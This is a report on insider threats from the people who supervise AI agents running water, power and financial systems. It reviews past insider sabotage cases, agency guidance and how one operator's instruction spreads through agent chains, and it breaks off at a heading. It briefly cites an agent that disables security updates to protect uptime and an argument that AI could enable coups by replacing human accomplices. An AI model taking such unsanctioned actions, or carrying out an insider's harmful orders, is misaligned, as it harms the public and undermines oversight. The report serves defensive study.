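# Insider threats from the human operators who supervise AI-run critical infrastructure

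## Who supervises AI-run infrastructure, and what an insider threat is

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will harm it through that access, deliberately or carelessly. Companies that run power grids, water systems, telecoms networks and payment systems have always faced this risk, since an engineer who can stop a pump for maintenance can also stop it out of spite. Some of these companies have begun to give work to AI agents. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that reads information about its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out through other software without a person directing each step. A few people supervise the agents. If one of them means harm, gives in to a threat or exceeds their authority, the agents may carry out that person's instructions faster and on a larger scale than the person could alone.

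An agent system is a group of agents that share tools and pass tasks to one another. Usually one of them, the orchestrating agent, splits an instruction into tasks and assigns these to the rest. The supervising operator is the person who gives the agents their instructions. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) that some systems can create further agents by themselves to handle parts of a task. The supervising operator may therefore not know how many agents are at work.

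### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), broadly defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's premises, equipment, networks or people, or who knows its workings. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. By this definition, almost everyone who has ever worked at a water company is an insider, and the word implies no wrongdoing. Discussing actual incidents requires a narrower definition, so from here on "insider" means a person who uses legitimate access in a way that harms the organisation or the public.

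Security practitioners usually sort insiders into three kinds. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, interviewed for SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), lists them as malicious, negligent and compromised. A malicious insider intends the harm, such as a supervising operator who is passed over for promotion and tells the agents to run the pumps until they fail. A negligent insider doesn't intend harm but ignores a rule or takes too little care, perhaps by pasting into the live system an instruction meant for the test system. A compromised insider's access is used to carry out someone else's intent. A criminal may have stolen the supervising operator's login without the operator knowing, or may be threatening the operator's family so that the operator knowingly types the instruction. An operator who acts under threat is better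 described as "coerced".

The official categories do not exactly match these three. CISA separates unintentional threats (negligence and accidents) from intentional ones, then adds collusion with outsiders and threats from third parties such as contractors. It does not list coercion separately. The closest category is collusion, but that suggests a willing partner. *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, gives firmer official support for including coercion. It warns that foreign adversaries put resources into exploiting or co-opting people inside infrastructure companies. It also notes that in the vast majority of documented cases, the person became a threat over time. A clean record at hiring is therefore weak evidence about someone fifteen years into the job.

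One awkward case is the supervising operator who knowingly breaks a rule for a good reason, such as overriding a pressure limit to keep a hospital supplied during a storm. CISA's scheme would class this operator as negligent, because negligent insiders under that scheme generally know the rules and choose to ignore them. That seems morally harsh, but it is about right for security purposes, since the harm to the pipes is the same whatever the motive.

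The kinds of insider threat are hard to tell apart from the outside. Rex Booth, the security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to know whether malice, a mistake or a hijacked account explains their actions. This is even harder for an AI agent, because the text it receives from an authorised account may be identical whether the writer is angry, careless or under threat.

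Booth and others would also extend the word "insider" to AI agents themselves. An agent can do damage without anyone intending it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Such damage comes from a fault in the agent, which has its own causes and remedies, whereas the insiders discussed here are people who use agents. Official guidance on insider threats has so far included little about them. CISA revised its main insider threat guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld reports that the new material on AI deals with outsiders who use AI to deceive staff. It does not cover employees who misuse their organisation's own agents.

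### Two meanings of "operator"

An operator in a control room is a person at a desk, but AI developers use the word for a customer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic thinks its Claude models should behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that reach the model through its programming interface, typically to build products. They usually address the model through a system prompt, or standing instruction, which is text that shapes everything an agent does until somebody changes it. Anthropic distinguishes operators from users, who type into the conversation itself, but it assigns both labels by role, so one person can be both. A Claude agent that directs other Claude agents also counts as their operator or user.

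The infrastructure sector also uses "operator" inconsistently. The California Independent System Operator is an organisation. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, uses "owners and operators" for companies and "operators" for the staff who respond to alarms. A reader used to the AI developer's meaning could easily conclude that an organisation had approved an action when only one person on a night shift had. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "supervising operator" only for a person and "infrastructure owner" for the company or public body responsible for the service.

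### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes, as opposed to office systems that handle email and invoices. CISA and its partners take their definition from the US standards institute NIST, which describes OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment and directly detect or cause changes in it. This includes building and fire control systems as well as industrial ones. Unlike in office computing, a wrong command can flood a street or burn out a motor, and restoring from a backup can't undo that damage.

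Engineers commonly picture OT as a stack of layers known as the Purdue model. The nine agencies use it to show where AI is already deployed or could be.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one piece of a process automatically | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
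| 2 | Supervision of one process, including control-room screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stores of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, and recommendations to the people in charge |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company-wide networks | AI agents and language models for office workflow; analysis of combined OT and office data |

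Readings travel up the stack and commands travel down. At a water company, a pressure sensor at level 0 reports to a small controller at level 1, which speeds up or slows down a pump. At level 2, staff monitor many such controllers through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) and can change a controller's target pressure.

Predictive models, which are trained on sensor data to forecast values or flag anomalies, are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which accept instructions in ordinary language, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often with data exported from the lower levels. The agencies want to keep that separation, so they prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in.

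This arrangement is very useful for limiting insider risk. If a language-model agent at level 4 cannot send commands to lower levels, a malicious supervising operator can make it write a false report but cannot make it close a valve. The false report may still do harm if somebody at level 2 acts on it, but that takes a second person and some time. If the agent can send commands to level 2, the operator can do harm without waiting for a second person to act.

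### How far AI runs infrastructure today

The best-described agent system in a working control room belongs to the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Its agents review outage requests, which the owners of power stations and transmission lines must submit before taking equipment out of service. California ISO then has to determine whether the grid can run reliably without that equipment. While the agent system was still a pilot, Latitude Media described how staff did this manually. Staff in several departments read each request, searched for similar cases and operating procedures, typed figures into the grid software and ran calculations.

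Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and that roughly 3,000 outages are active at any one time. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing each day of outages. Some requests enter the process 90 to 120 days ahead and pass through several stages, and all the details and modelling must be complete by the time a request reaches real-time operations.

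California ISO and the software company OATI, where Khuhro is a senior vice president, built a set of specialised agents. One reviews the next day's outages each night, flags anomalies and writes reports. Another answers staff questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages continuously and raises an alert when conditions change. Other agents combine these functions. All the agents share context through an orchestrating agent, and either it or an event can trigger the combined agents to start work. Staff use the system through a chatbot, the nightly reports and a map of spare capacity by area.

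Every night the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers begin their day. It runs modelling and market-impact checks, compares the requests with past outages and searches for telling keywords. Human reviewers keep the final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. The difference between the eight minutes and the 40 hours does not measure the time saved, because the reviewers still have work to do after the agents finish. Latitude Media reported that during the pilot California ISO was still establishing how long one review took by hand. The public figures also come through the vendor, which has a product to sell. Still, the system is live and people use it daily.

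An insider at California ISO who tampered with the AI agents' standing instructions might be able to suppress a warning about a risky outage. A human reviewer would still have to approve the outage, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

Most deployments, like California's, still only advise. Latitude Media notes that the tools energy companies have tried or adopted mostly forecast things such as demand and prices. At the 2026 industry panel that Khuhro recounts, the Electric Power Research Institute presented a plan for a future control room in which AI helps with switching and dispatch while a human stays in the loop and keeps manual control. This evidence comes from trade accounts and conference talks rather than a systematic count,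 but it is consistent.

The clearest exception is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control acid gas removal there, without anyone approving each adjustment. Acid gas removal strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas, generally by washing it with an amine, which the plant then cleans with steam and reuses. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the supplier, Yokogawa, first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and checked their reliability. Yokogawa then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions, and extended their control in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine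 and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies made their announcement.

Fadhili's agents learned by trial and error to run one fixed process and, unlike language models, can't take on a new task from a written description. A malicious employee there would probably have to attack the training, the targets or the control system, which takes specialist knowledge. California's agents understand plain English but control nothing. The insider problem becomes serious where an infrastructure owner combines the two abilities, so that a person can operate equipment by typing a sentence.

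### What the agencies advise

At least for now, CISA and its partners advise infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a human is in the loop. They urge caution because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

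The May 2026 guidance is blunter, although it mainly concerns office computing and refers readers to the earlier document for governing AI in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. Yet they open by stating that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities, without saying which systems or how many.

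The two statements are partly compatible. An agent that summarises outage requests works in critical infrastructure, but its task is arguably low-risk because a person makes the decision afterwards. It is much harder to explain how a task could support a mission-critical capability and also be low-risk and non-sensitive. Most probably, organisations are already using agents in ways the advice doesn't recommend. The advice is also meant to be temporary. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and then expanding agents' access and independence in stages, and they link their caution to the current immaturity of security practices and standards. An infrastructure owner who followed the advice could therefore have agents controlling pumps in some years' time.

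The risk of a task also depends on who gives the instructions. In the agencies' example of an insider, a person slips an order to clean up the firewall logs into a harmless-sounding request for an agent to install security patches.

### An example utility

This report uses an invented water company as a concrete case for testing each control. The company has 300 pumping stations, which 40 AI agents help run under one orchestrating agent. One supervising operator is on duty each shift, and 12 people in all are allowed to instruct the agents.

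These language-model agents work at level 3 of the Purdue model. They read pressures, flows and tank levels, and can change pump schedules and pressure targets through the SCADA system without approval for each step. Controllers at the stations then start, stop or slow the pumps. The company has combined the plain-English instructions used in California with the direct control used at Fadhili, which goes further than either guidance document recommends.

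On an ordinary night, the supervising operator might ask for lower pressure in one district so that a crew can repair a main. The orchestrating agent identifies the stations involved and sends the changes to the agents responsible for them. It handles an instruction covering all 300 stations the same way. The other 11 people keep their access while off duty, and any of the 12 can send an instruction without a colleague's agreement.

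## What insiders did in industrial control and finance, and which controls failed

The example utility trusts 12 people to instruct its agents. Infrastructure owners and banks placed the same kind of trust in individuals long before AI agents existed, and some of those individuals abused it. Courts, regulators and official inquiries have examined several of the cases in detail. None of the people described here used AI agents, but their cases show which ordinary controls failed against people who already knew the system. An infrastructure owner that adds agents will probably start with much the same controls.

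### Three water systems and the people who had left them

Vitek Boden was site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed a radio-controlled SCADA system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the firm, and the next month the council turned him down for a job. He had never worked for the council, and by then he had no legitimate access. Abrams and Weiss still call him the "ultimate insider" because he knew the system well. Their paper, *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, draws on the court record. Boden also had a radio and a pumping-station controller that belonged to Hunter Watertech, and a laptop loaded with the firm's configuration software.

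From his car, Boden sent commands that appeared to come from genuine pumping stations in the 142-station system. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. According to Abrams and Weiss, he sent such commands on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000. The worst result came on 26 March, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Maroochy attack. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed, polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and ran into a tidal canal.

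The faults had begun by early February at the latest, and Idaho National Laboratory dates the first to late January. The council suspected the new installation and called Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check it. The faults continued, and because the system kept no logs, the engineers could see little of what was happening. They began recording the radio traffic in early February, and on 16 March they confirmed that a person was causing the faults.

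One of the investigators, Mr Yager, had noticed that the corrupting messages carried the identification number of station 14, where the equipment was working properly. He renumbered the real station as 3, so that anything still arriving from "14" had to be false. The intruder switched to another number and was not caught for more than five weeks. In their overview, Abrams and Weiss attribute the arrest to a chance traffic stop, but in their detailed account Boden was already under surveillance when police pulled him over. The second version is more likely because it appears alongside details of the trial evidence.

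The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the number of faults did not return to normal until October. A judge sentenced Boden to two years in prison. The radio network took commands from any device that gave a plausible station number, and nobody appears to have asked for the equipment back. Abrams and Weiss found that neither organisation had a cyber security policy, and they saw no sign that the service contract gave the contractor or its staff any security duties.

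Wyatt Travnichek worked for the Post Rock Rural Water District in Kansas from January 2018 until he resigned in January 2019. His duties included logging in remotely after hours to monitor the plant. The district served more than 1,500 retail customers and 10 wholesale customers across eight counties, according to the *Indictment* (U.S. District Court, District of Kansas, 2021). On the evening of 27 March 2019, about two months after he left, somebody shut down the plant and turned off one of its filters using the remote login, which required no special equipment.

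Investigators traced the login to Travnichek's phone and established that he had it with him at the time. He told them he had been drunk and remembered nothing of that night, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas' *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (2021). He pleaded guilty to tampering with a public water system and to recklessly damaging a protected computer. Both sides recommended a sentence of a year and a day.

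According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Kansas attack, it is unknown how long the shutdown went unnoticed. The loss seems to have been small. A customer service specialist at the district said the shutdown had no effect on customers' drinking water, and the indictment gives the financial damage only as at least $5,000, the minimum for the charge. Access control failed because staff shared one set of login details and the district did not change them when Travnichek resigned. Idaho National Laboratory adds that security staff would have been unlikely to treat the login as suspicious, since several authorised people used the same account.

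Rambler Gallo was the instrumentation and control technician for a private company that ran the water treatment plant for Discovery Bay, California, a town of about 15,000 people. He maintained the plant's controllers and had full access to its SCADA system. The company kept that system on a private network with no direct internet connection, though staff could reach it from one laptop at the plant. According to the *Indictment* (U.S. District Court, Northern District of California, 2023), Gallo installed remote-control software on the laptop and on his own computer, which let him reach the system from outside the plant.

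He resigned on 9 December 2020. Prosecutors alleged that on 15 and 16 January 2021 he connected from his own computer, uninstalled the software that monitored the plant's water pressure, filtration and chemical levels, and then turned off the servers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility*, 2023). The indictment gives no time of discovery, but the open connection went unnoticed for more than five weeks after he left.

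Gallo pleaded guilty. A court sentenced him on 8 May 2024 (Water Education Foundation, *Man gets home confinement for cyber attack*). He received six months of home confinement and 36 months of probation, and had to pay $44,250 in restitution (St. Clair, 2024, *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced*). Prosecutors described the danger to public health as potential. The missing control was a check, when he left, of every route he had set up into the network. Cancelling his company login might not have been enough, because the route ran through software he had installed himself.

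### Doel 4 and San Francisco's network

On 5 August 2014, somebody used physical access to the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium to open a valve in the non-nuclear part of the plant and drain some 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and the unit shut down the same day, so the damage was quickly obvious. The reactor stayed out of service until December. Published estimates of the cost, including lost output, exceed €100 million, making this by far the most expensive of the industrial cases.

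Belgian investigators treated the incident as deliberate and almost certainly the work of someone authorised to be on the site, but they never identified the culprit. One person could reach and open an important valve without a colleague present, and nothing at the site recorded who had done it. The lack of a record matters even to an owner who has accepted unaccompanied access to the valve, because everyone who was on site that day remains a possible suspect.

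Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, did his damage by withholding passwords. He had built much of the fibre network that carried the city's email, payroll and police records, and by 2008 nobody else had the passwords needed to administer it. When managers moved to take him off the work that July, he refused to give them working ones. Police arrested him, and he handed the passwords over only when the mayor visited him in jail.

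Childs's refusal was open from the start, but the city's dependence on him had built up less noticeably. For 12 days the city could not administer its network, although the network kept running. A jury convicted Childs in 2010 under California's computer crime law. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and a court later ordered him to pay about $1.5 million in restitution, mostly for the city's work to regain control and check for weaknesses.

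Childs said he was protecting the network from people who were not competent to run it, and some network engineers sympathised. His case is unlike that of someone who releases sewage into a canal, but he is still an insider under the definition used here, because he used access the city had given him to lock the city out. The missing control was a second administrator, or at least a sealed copy of the passwords held by someone else.

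### Oldsmar and the trouble with attribution

One well-known water incident may not belong among these cases. On 5 February 2021, a worker at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, which supplies 15,000 customers, reported that the cursor on his screen was moving by itself. It raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Staff immediately reversed the change. Officials said that it would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water, and that the plant had alarms to catch it.

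In December 2022, Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on Oldsmar still described the incident as an attack by an outsider who had very likely exploited shared passwords and an outdated operating system. Four months later, Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reported a different account from Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident. He called it a "non-event" and said the likely cause was a mistake by the same employee whom officials had praised for catching the supposed attack. He said the FBI had reached that conclusion after a four-month investigation.

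The FBI's own statement, quoted in Vice's *Much Hyped Water Plant Hack Wasn't a Hack, Was Actually User Error*, was more careful than Braithwaite's version. The bureau said only that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, and it did not mention an employee's error. CyberScoop noted that both statements differed greatly from what local police had said in 2021. Employee error now looks like the best explanation, but the evidence for it is mainly one former official's recollection of what the FBI told the city.

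If Braithwaite is right about how long the investigation lasted, the FBI had finished by the summer of 2021, and specialists kept drawing lessons for well over a year afterwards from an attack that probably never happened. Ordinary practice at the plant contributed to the confusion. Supervisors regularly watched the screens from home, so a cursor moving by itself was not unusual, and staff shared usernames and passwords, so a login did not identify a person. The same uncertainty could easily have put an innocent employee under suspicion of sabotage.

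At Maroochy, Boden tried to use this kind of doubt in his defence. He argued that system malfunctions or errors by council staff could have produced some of the messages behind the charges, and he pointed to near-identical messages from other addresses on the same day. Two engineers testified that people trying to repair the damage had sent those messages. The prosecution could answer him because Yager, the investigator in Abrams and Weiss' account, had logged the attacks, and the start-up and shut-down times on Boden's laptop matched that log.

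### Barings and Société Générale

Banks have more experience than utilities of limiting what one trusted employee can do, yet two of them still lost enormous sums. Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. He was in charge of both trading on the exchange floor and the settlement office, which confirmed trades, paid for them and reported on them to headquarters. Settlement staff normally discover when a trader's figures are wrong, but in Singapore they worked for Leeson.

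From 1992 Leeson put losing trades into an account meant for minor errors and kept the account out of the reports that Barings' London office used. He then made larger bets to win the money back. This lasted more than two and a half years, until he fled Singapore in February 1995. The Bank of England's board of banking supervision, which investigated the collapse, put the losses at £827 million, more than Barings could survive. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

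The missing control at Barings was separation of duties, which divides tasks so that no one person can both commit a harmful act and conceal it. In the summer of 1994 internal auditors warned the bank's managers that Leeson had too much power over both trading and settlement. They recommended that he give up settlement, but nobody made him do so. London meanwhile sent very large sums to Singapore to cover his positions without establishing what the money was for. The hidden losses were about £208 million at the end of 1994, so roughly three quarters of the final loss came in the next two months.

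Société Générale in Paris had separate departments for making trades and for checking and processing them. Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader there, had worked in the checking department before 2005 and knew what its staff looked for and when. His job allowed him to take small positions that largely cancelled each other out. Instead he bet heavily in one direction on European share indices and entered fictitious trades to make the bets look balanced. He cancelled or replaced the fictitious trades before anyone needed to confirm them with the supposed other party.

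Kerviel began making unauthorised trades in 2005, and they became very large in 2007. The bank uncovered them in January 2008, when his open positions came to about €50 billion. Closing those positions lost the bank €4.9 billion. A French court convicted him in 2010 and sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended.

The bank's internal inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's activity from 2006 onwards. The control staff mostly followed their procedures. They asked Kerviel or his desk for an explanation and closed the alert when they received one, and they had no duty to check whether it was true. In late 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank with questions about his trading, and the bank's answer largely repeated what he had told it. No single person saw all the alerts. Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he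 was doing. The criminal courts did not accept this as a defence, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed so much to the loss.

### Which failures recur

Leaving out Oldsmar, where there may have been no insider, the cases sort roughly as follows.

| Case | Access outlasted the job | One person held incompatible roles | Others explained warnings away |
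|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Partly: he kept equipment and software | No | Yes, at first |
| Post Rock, 2019 | Yes | No | None known |
| Discovery Bay, 2021 | Yes | Partly: he maintained the system and made his own way into it | None known |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| San Francisco, 2008 | No | Yes | Not the main cause |
| Barings, 1995 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Société Générale, 2008 | No | No, but he knew the checks from an earlier post | Yes |

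Access that outlasts a job is the easiest of these failures to fix, and it accounts for most of the water cases. Employers have to remove that access quickly. In the 2025 case of the Akhter brothers, prosecutors said the two acted within minutes of being dismissed by a US government contractor. Employers also have to remove more than passwords. If one of the example utility's 12 people resigns, the company can delete that person's login, provided the 12 do not share one, but the agents would still follow any standing instruction the person wrote before leaving. Gallo's remote-control software similarly remained in place after he left.

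Prompt removal of access would not have stopped Leeson or Childs, because both were doing jobs their employers had given them. Leeson could hide what he did, and a supervising operator who can change both the pump schedules and the reports that agents write about the pumps is in a similar position. Childs hid nothing in the end, but nobody could replace him at short notice. An operator who alone understands how the agents are set up is closer to his case.

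The closed alerts are harder to deal with, because the people who closed them had understandable reasons. At Maroochy the system was new, and new systems have faults. At Société Générale each alert came with an explanation that sounded like normal trading. The owner of an agent system in its first year would have plenty of innocent explanations for odd behaviour at a pumping station, probably more than with a conventional control system. Société Générale needed someone independent of the trading desk who had to verify the explanations, and more alerts would not have helped.

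How long an insider lasted also depended a good deal on whether the harm was physical. Leeson and Kerviel went on for years because the damage existed only in records they could influence. People notice a damaged turbine or sewage in a canal, even if the cause takes longer to find. But noticing the harm helps only if it arrives slowly enough for somebody to respond. Boden made dozens of trips over eight weeks to interfere with a system of 142 stations, which gave the engineers time to study him. In the example utility, one instruction to the orchestrating agent can reach all 300 stations in one night.

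### A model of insider attacks on power grids

Researchers at Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn have tried to estimate how much a given control would reduce the risk in electricity transmission, which cases like these cannot show. KeAi Publishing's *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids* (November 2026) summarises their work. The researchers' model treats a grid's control systems as moving between states, from normal operation to serious compromise, with a probability for each move. They calculate how likely the system is to be in each state over the long run and weigh that against the consequences.

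An outside attacker usually has to get through several barriers before reaching critical equipment. An insider, or an outsider with inside help, already has some of the privileges and knowledge needed to bypass them. In the model, such attacks therefore reach the high-impact states in fewer steps, and each step is more likely to succeed. A security team that judges danger by the number of suspicious steps it can see will tend to underestimate insiders. At Post Rock, for example, the whole attack consisted of a valid login and a few ordinary commands.

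The researchers then simulated several protective measures. Zero-trust segmentation, which divides a network into small zones and checks every request between them, even from insiders, performed best overall. It reduced modelled exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55%. Privileged access workstations, which are tightly restricted computers used only for administrative work, better protected the link between computers and physical equipment, where they cut modelled exposure by 45.58%. Requiring such workstations, if properly enforced, would have blocked access from Travnichek's phone and Gallo's home computer.

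The large percentages need care because segmentation improved on the baseline by only 7.6% on the researchers' combined score, which balances the different kinds of risk. A measure can nearly eliminate one route to harm and barely change the total, because the other routes remain open. KeAi Publishing reports that no single measure substantially reduced every major kind of risk. The results also come from simulations, so the decimal places don't indicate precision about real grids. The general finding that insiders need fewer steps is more convincing than any of the numbers, because people who already have access can skip the steps needed to gain it.

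The best measure also depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and supply-chain attackers. An infrastructure owner choosing between controls with such a model therefore needs to know roughly what share of attackers are insiders.

### What caught offenders cannot show about frequency

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often people with access misuse it. That would require a count of all harmful acts, including those nobody detected or reported, and of all the people who had access and never misused it. For water systems, even the count of harmful acts is incomplete. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) notes that no comprehensive public compilation of incidents existed, and it covers only malicious incidents that were disclosed and documented, so it would omit a case in which a utility quietly dismissed a technician and changed the passwords.

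New cases still reach court. Robert Bullock, a former employee of the water department in Stoughton, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty in March 2025 to tampering with a water system. The government asked for a year and a day in prison, but the judge sentenced him to time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water*. When sentences are this light, some owners may well decide that a prosecution is not worth the publicity, but that is a guess about their motives and can't be used to estimate how many cases never reach court.

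The sample is small and probably skewed. Former employees with a grievance are natural suspects, and a phone or a stolen radio ties them to the act. A current employee who causes occasional faults that look like wear would be much harder to find. The Maroochy council blamed its own equipment for weeks as the faults multiplied, and if Boden had stopped in early March, it might never have learned that someone was causing them. A list of convicted insiders would also omit Doel 4, the costliest of the industrial cases.

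None of the people named above is known to have acted under threat. Coercion may be rare in these industries, or coerced employees may leave less evidence than Boden or Kerviel did because they do only what is demanded of them, use valid credentials and have no grievance for anyone to notice.

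## How one operator's instruction becomes action across many agents

Vitek Boden had to get in his car each time he wanted to interfere with Maroochy's pumps, but a supervising operator at the example utility only has to type a sentence. For the night-time repair mentioned earlier, the operator might type, "Lower pressure in the eastern district from 1 to 5 a.m. so the crew can work on the main."

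The orchestrating agent reads the operator's message together with its standing instruction. It finds the 14 stations that feed the district and works out a new pressure target for each. It then splits the work between the two agents responsible for those stations. One task might read "set station 88 to 2.5 bar from 01:00 to 05:00", with no mention of the crew or the operator's words. The two agents carry out their tasks through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Each call gives the SCADA system a station number, a pressure and a time. SCADA passes the targets to the controllers at the stations, and at 01:00 the controllers slow the pumps.

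| Step | Who or what could stop it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's words | The login check; a second person, if the owner requires one | The text, the account and the time |
| The orchestrating agent's plan | The agent, by refusing or asking a question; another agent that checks plans against policy; a person who approves the plan | The plan, and the agent's written reasoning if the owner keeps it |
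| Tasks for other agents | Rules on what each agent may accept or pass on | Messages between agents, possibly spread over several logs |
| Tool calls | A permission check on each call; a cap on changes per hour | The command, usually under the agent's identity |
| Equipment | An engineered limit; staff who respond to an alarm; the repair crew | Sensor readings and alarms |

An engineered limit is a bound that hardware or fixed software enforces and that no instruction to an agent can change, such as the maximum pressure set by a relief valve. Such limits help only if agents cannot change or bypass them, and CISA and its partners list bypassed safety processes among the risks that AI brings to operational technology.

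At the example utility, the instruction can reach the pumps without anyone but the supervising operator doing anything. Colleagues have no real chance to notice until the pumps have slowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving people several earlier chances. Staff should be able to watch and interrupt agents at work, and should have to approve important decisions in advance. The agencies also want staff to audit finished work and be able to reverse it, although staff can easily reset a pressure target but cannot undo a burst main. They add that the people who design or run the system, not the agents, should decide which actions need approval.

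The middle steps are the hardest to reconstruct afterwards. The agencies warn that agents may start secondary tasks or pass work down chains that the people in charge cannot always see. An investigator at the utility might have the operator's instruction and the 14 pressure changes but no way to establish why station 88 was on the list. The SCADA record may not help much, because it would normally name the agent that made the call and not the person who started the work.

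This arrangement changes how many accomplices an insider's plan needs, how much expertise it takes, how fast and how widely it takes effect, and how easily the insider can deny it.

### Fewer accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would not need their cooperation. The same reasoning applies, on a much smaller scale, to a water company.

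Suppose a plan needs k particular people, and each is willing to take part with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are willing is q^k. If q = 0.001, that chance is 1 in 1,000 for one person, 1 in a million for two, and 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) for five. Under these assumptions, an insider who could replace four accomplices with agents would raise that chance by a factor of a trillion.

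The 0.001 is an illustration, and the formula assumes that the plan needs particular people. If any of the example utility's 12 authorised people would do, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1.2%, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 1 in 15,000. That is far higher than the 1 in a million for two particular people, but two-person plans remain much rarer than one-person plans.

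The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Colleagues share managers and grievances. Suppose that 1% of workforces have a serious common grievance that raises each person's willingness to 5%, and that willingness elsewhere is low enough to keep the overall average at 0.1%. The chance that two given colleagues are both willing is then about 25 in a million, instead of 1 in a million. For five colleagues, the chance rises from 1 in a quadrillion to about 3 in a billion, roughly three million times higher. People also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites studies in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had. A manager can also pressure subordinates, and a criminal can threaten more than one employee.

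However, the formula leaves out the risk that someone the insider approaches will report the plan. Because of this risk, even two people willing to collude may never find each other. An insider who uses agents does not have to approach anyone.

The formula also overstates how much protection utilities and banks had before. Boden, Travnichek and Gallo had no known accomplices. Leeson needed London to keep sending money, but he deceived people there rather than recruiting them. Agents do not lower k for harm that one person could already do alone, because k was already 1. The argument matters for harm that used to take several people, such as changing 300 pumping stations in one night.

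A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong objects that someone who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. This is a serious problem for a coup leader, who wants to govern afterwards, but a smaller one for a saboteur, who needs the agents to obey for perhaps an hour and may not care what state they leave the system in. An embezzler would be somewhere in between, because the money has to arrive in the right account.

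The agents might also refuse, which would restore some of the lost protection. But if all 40 agents run on the same model, they would probably offer less protection than 40 colleagues, because the others are likely to accept any instruction that one of them accepts.

### Less expertise

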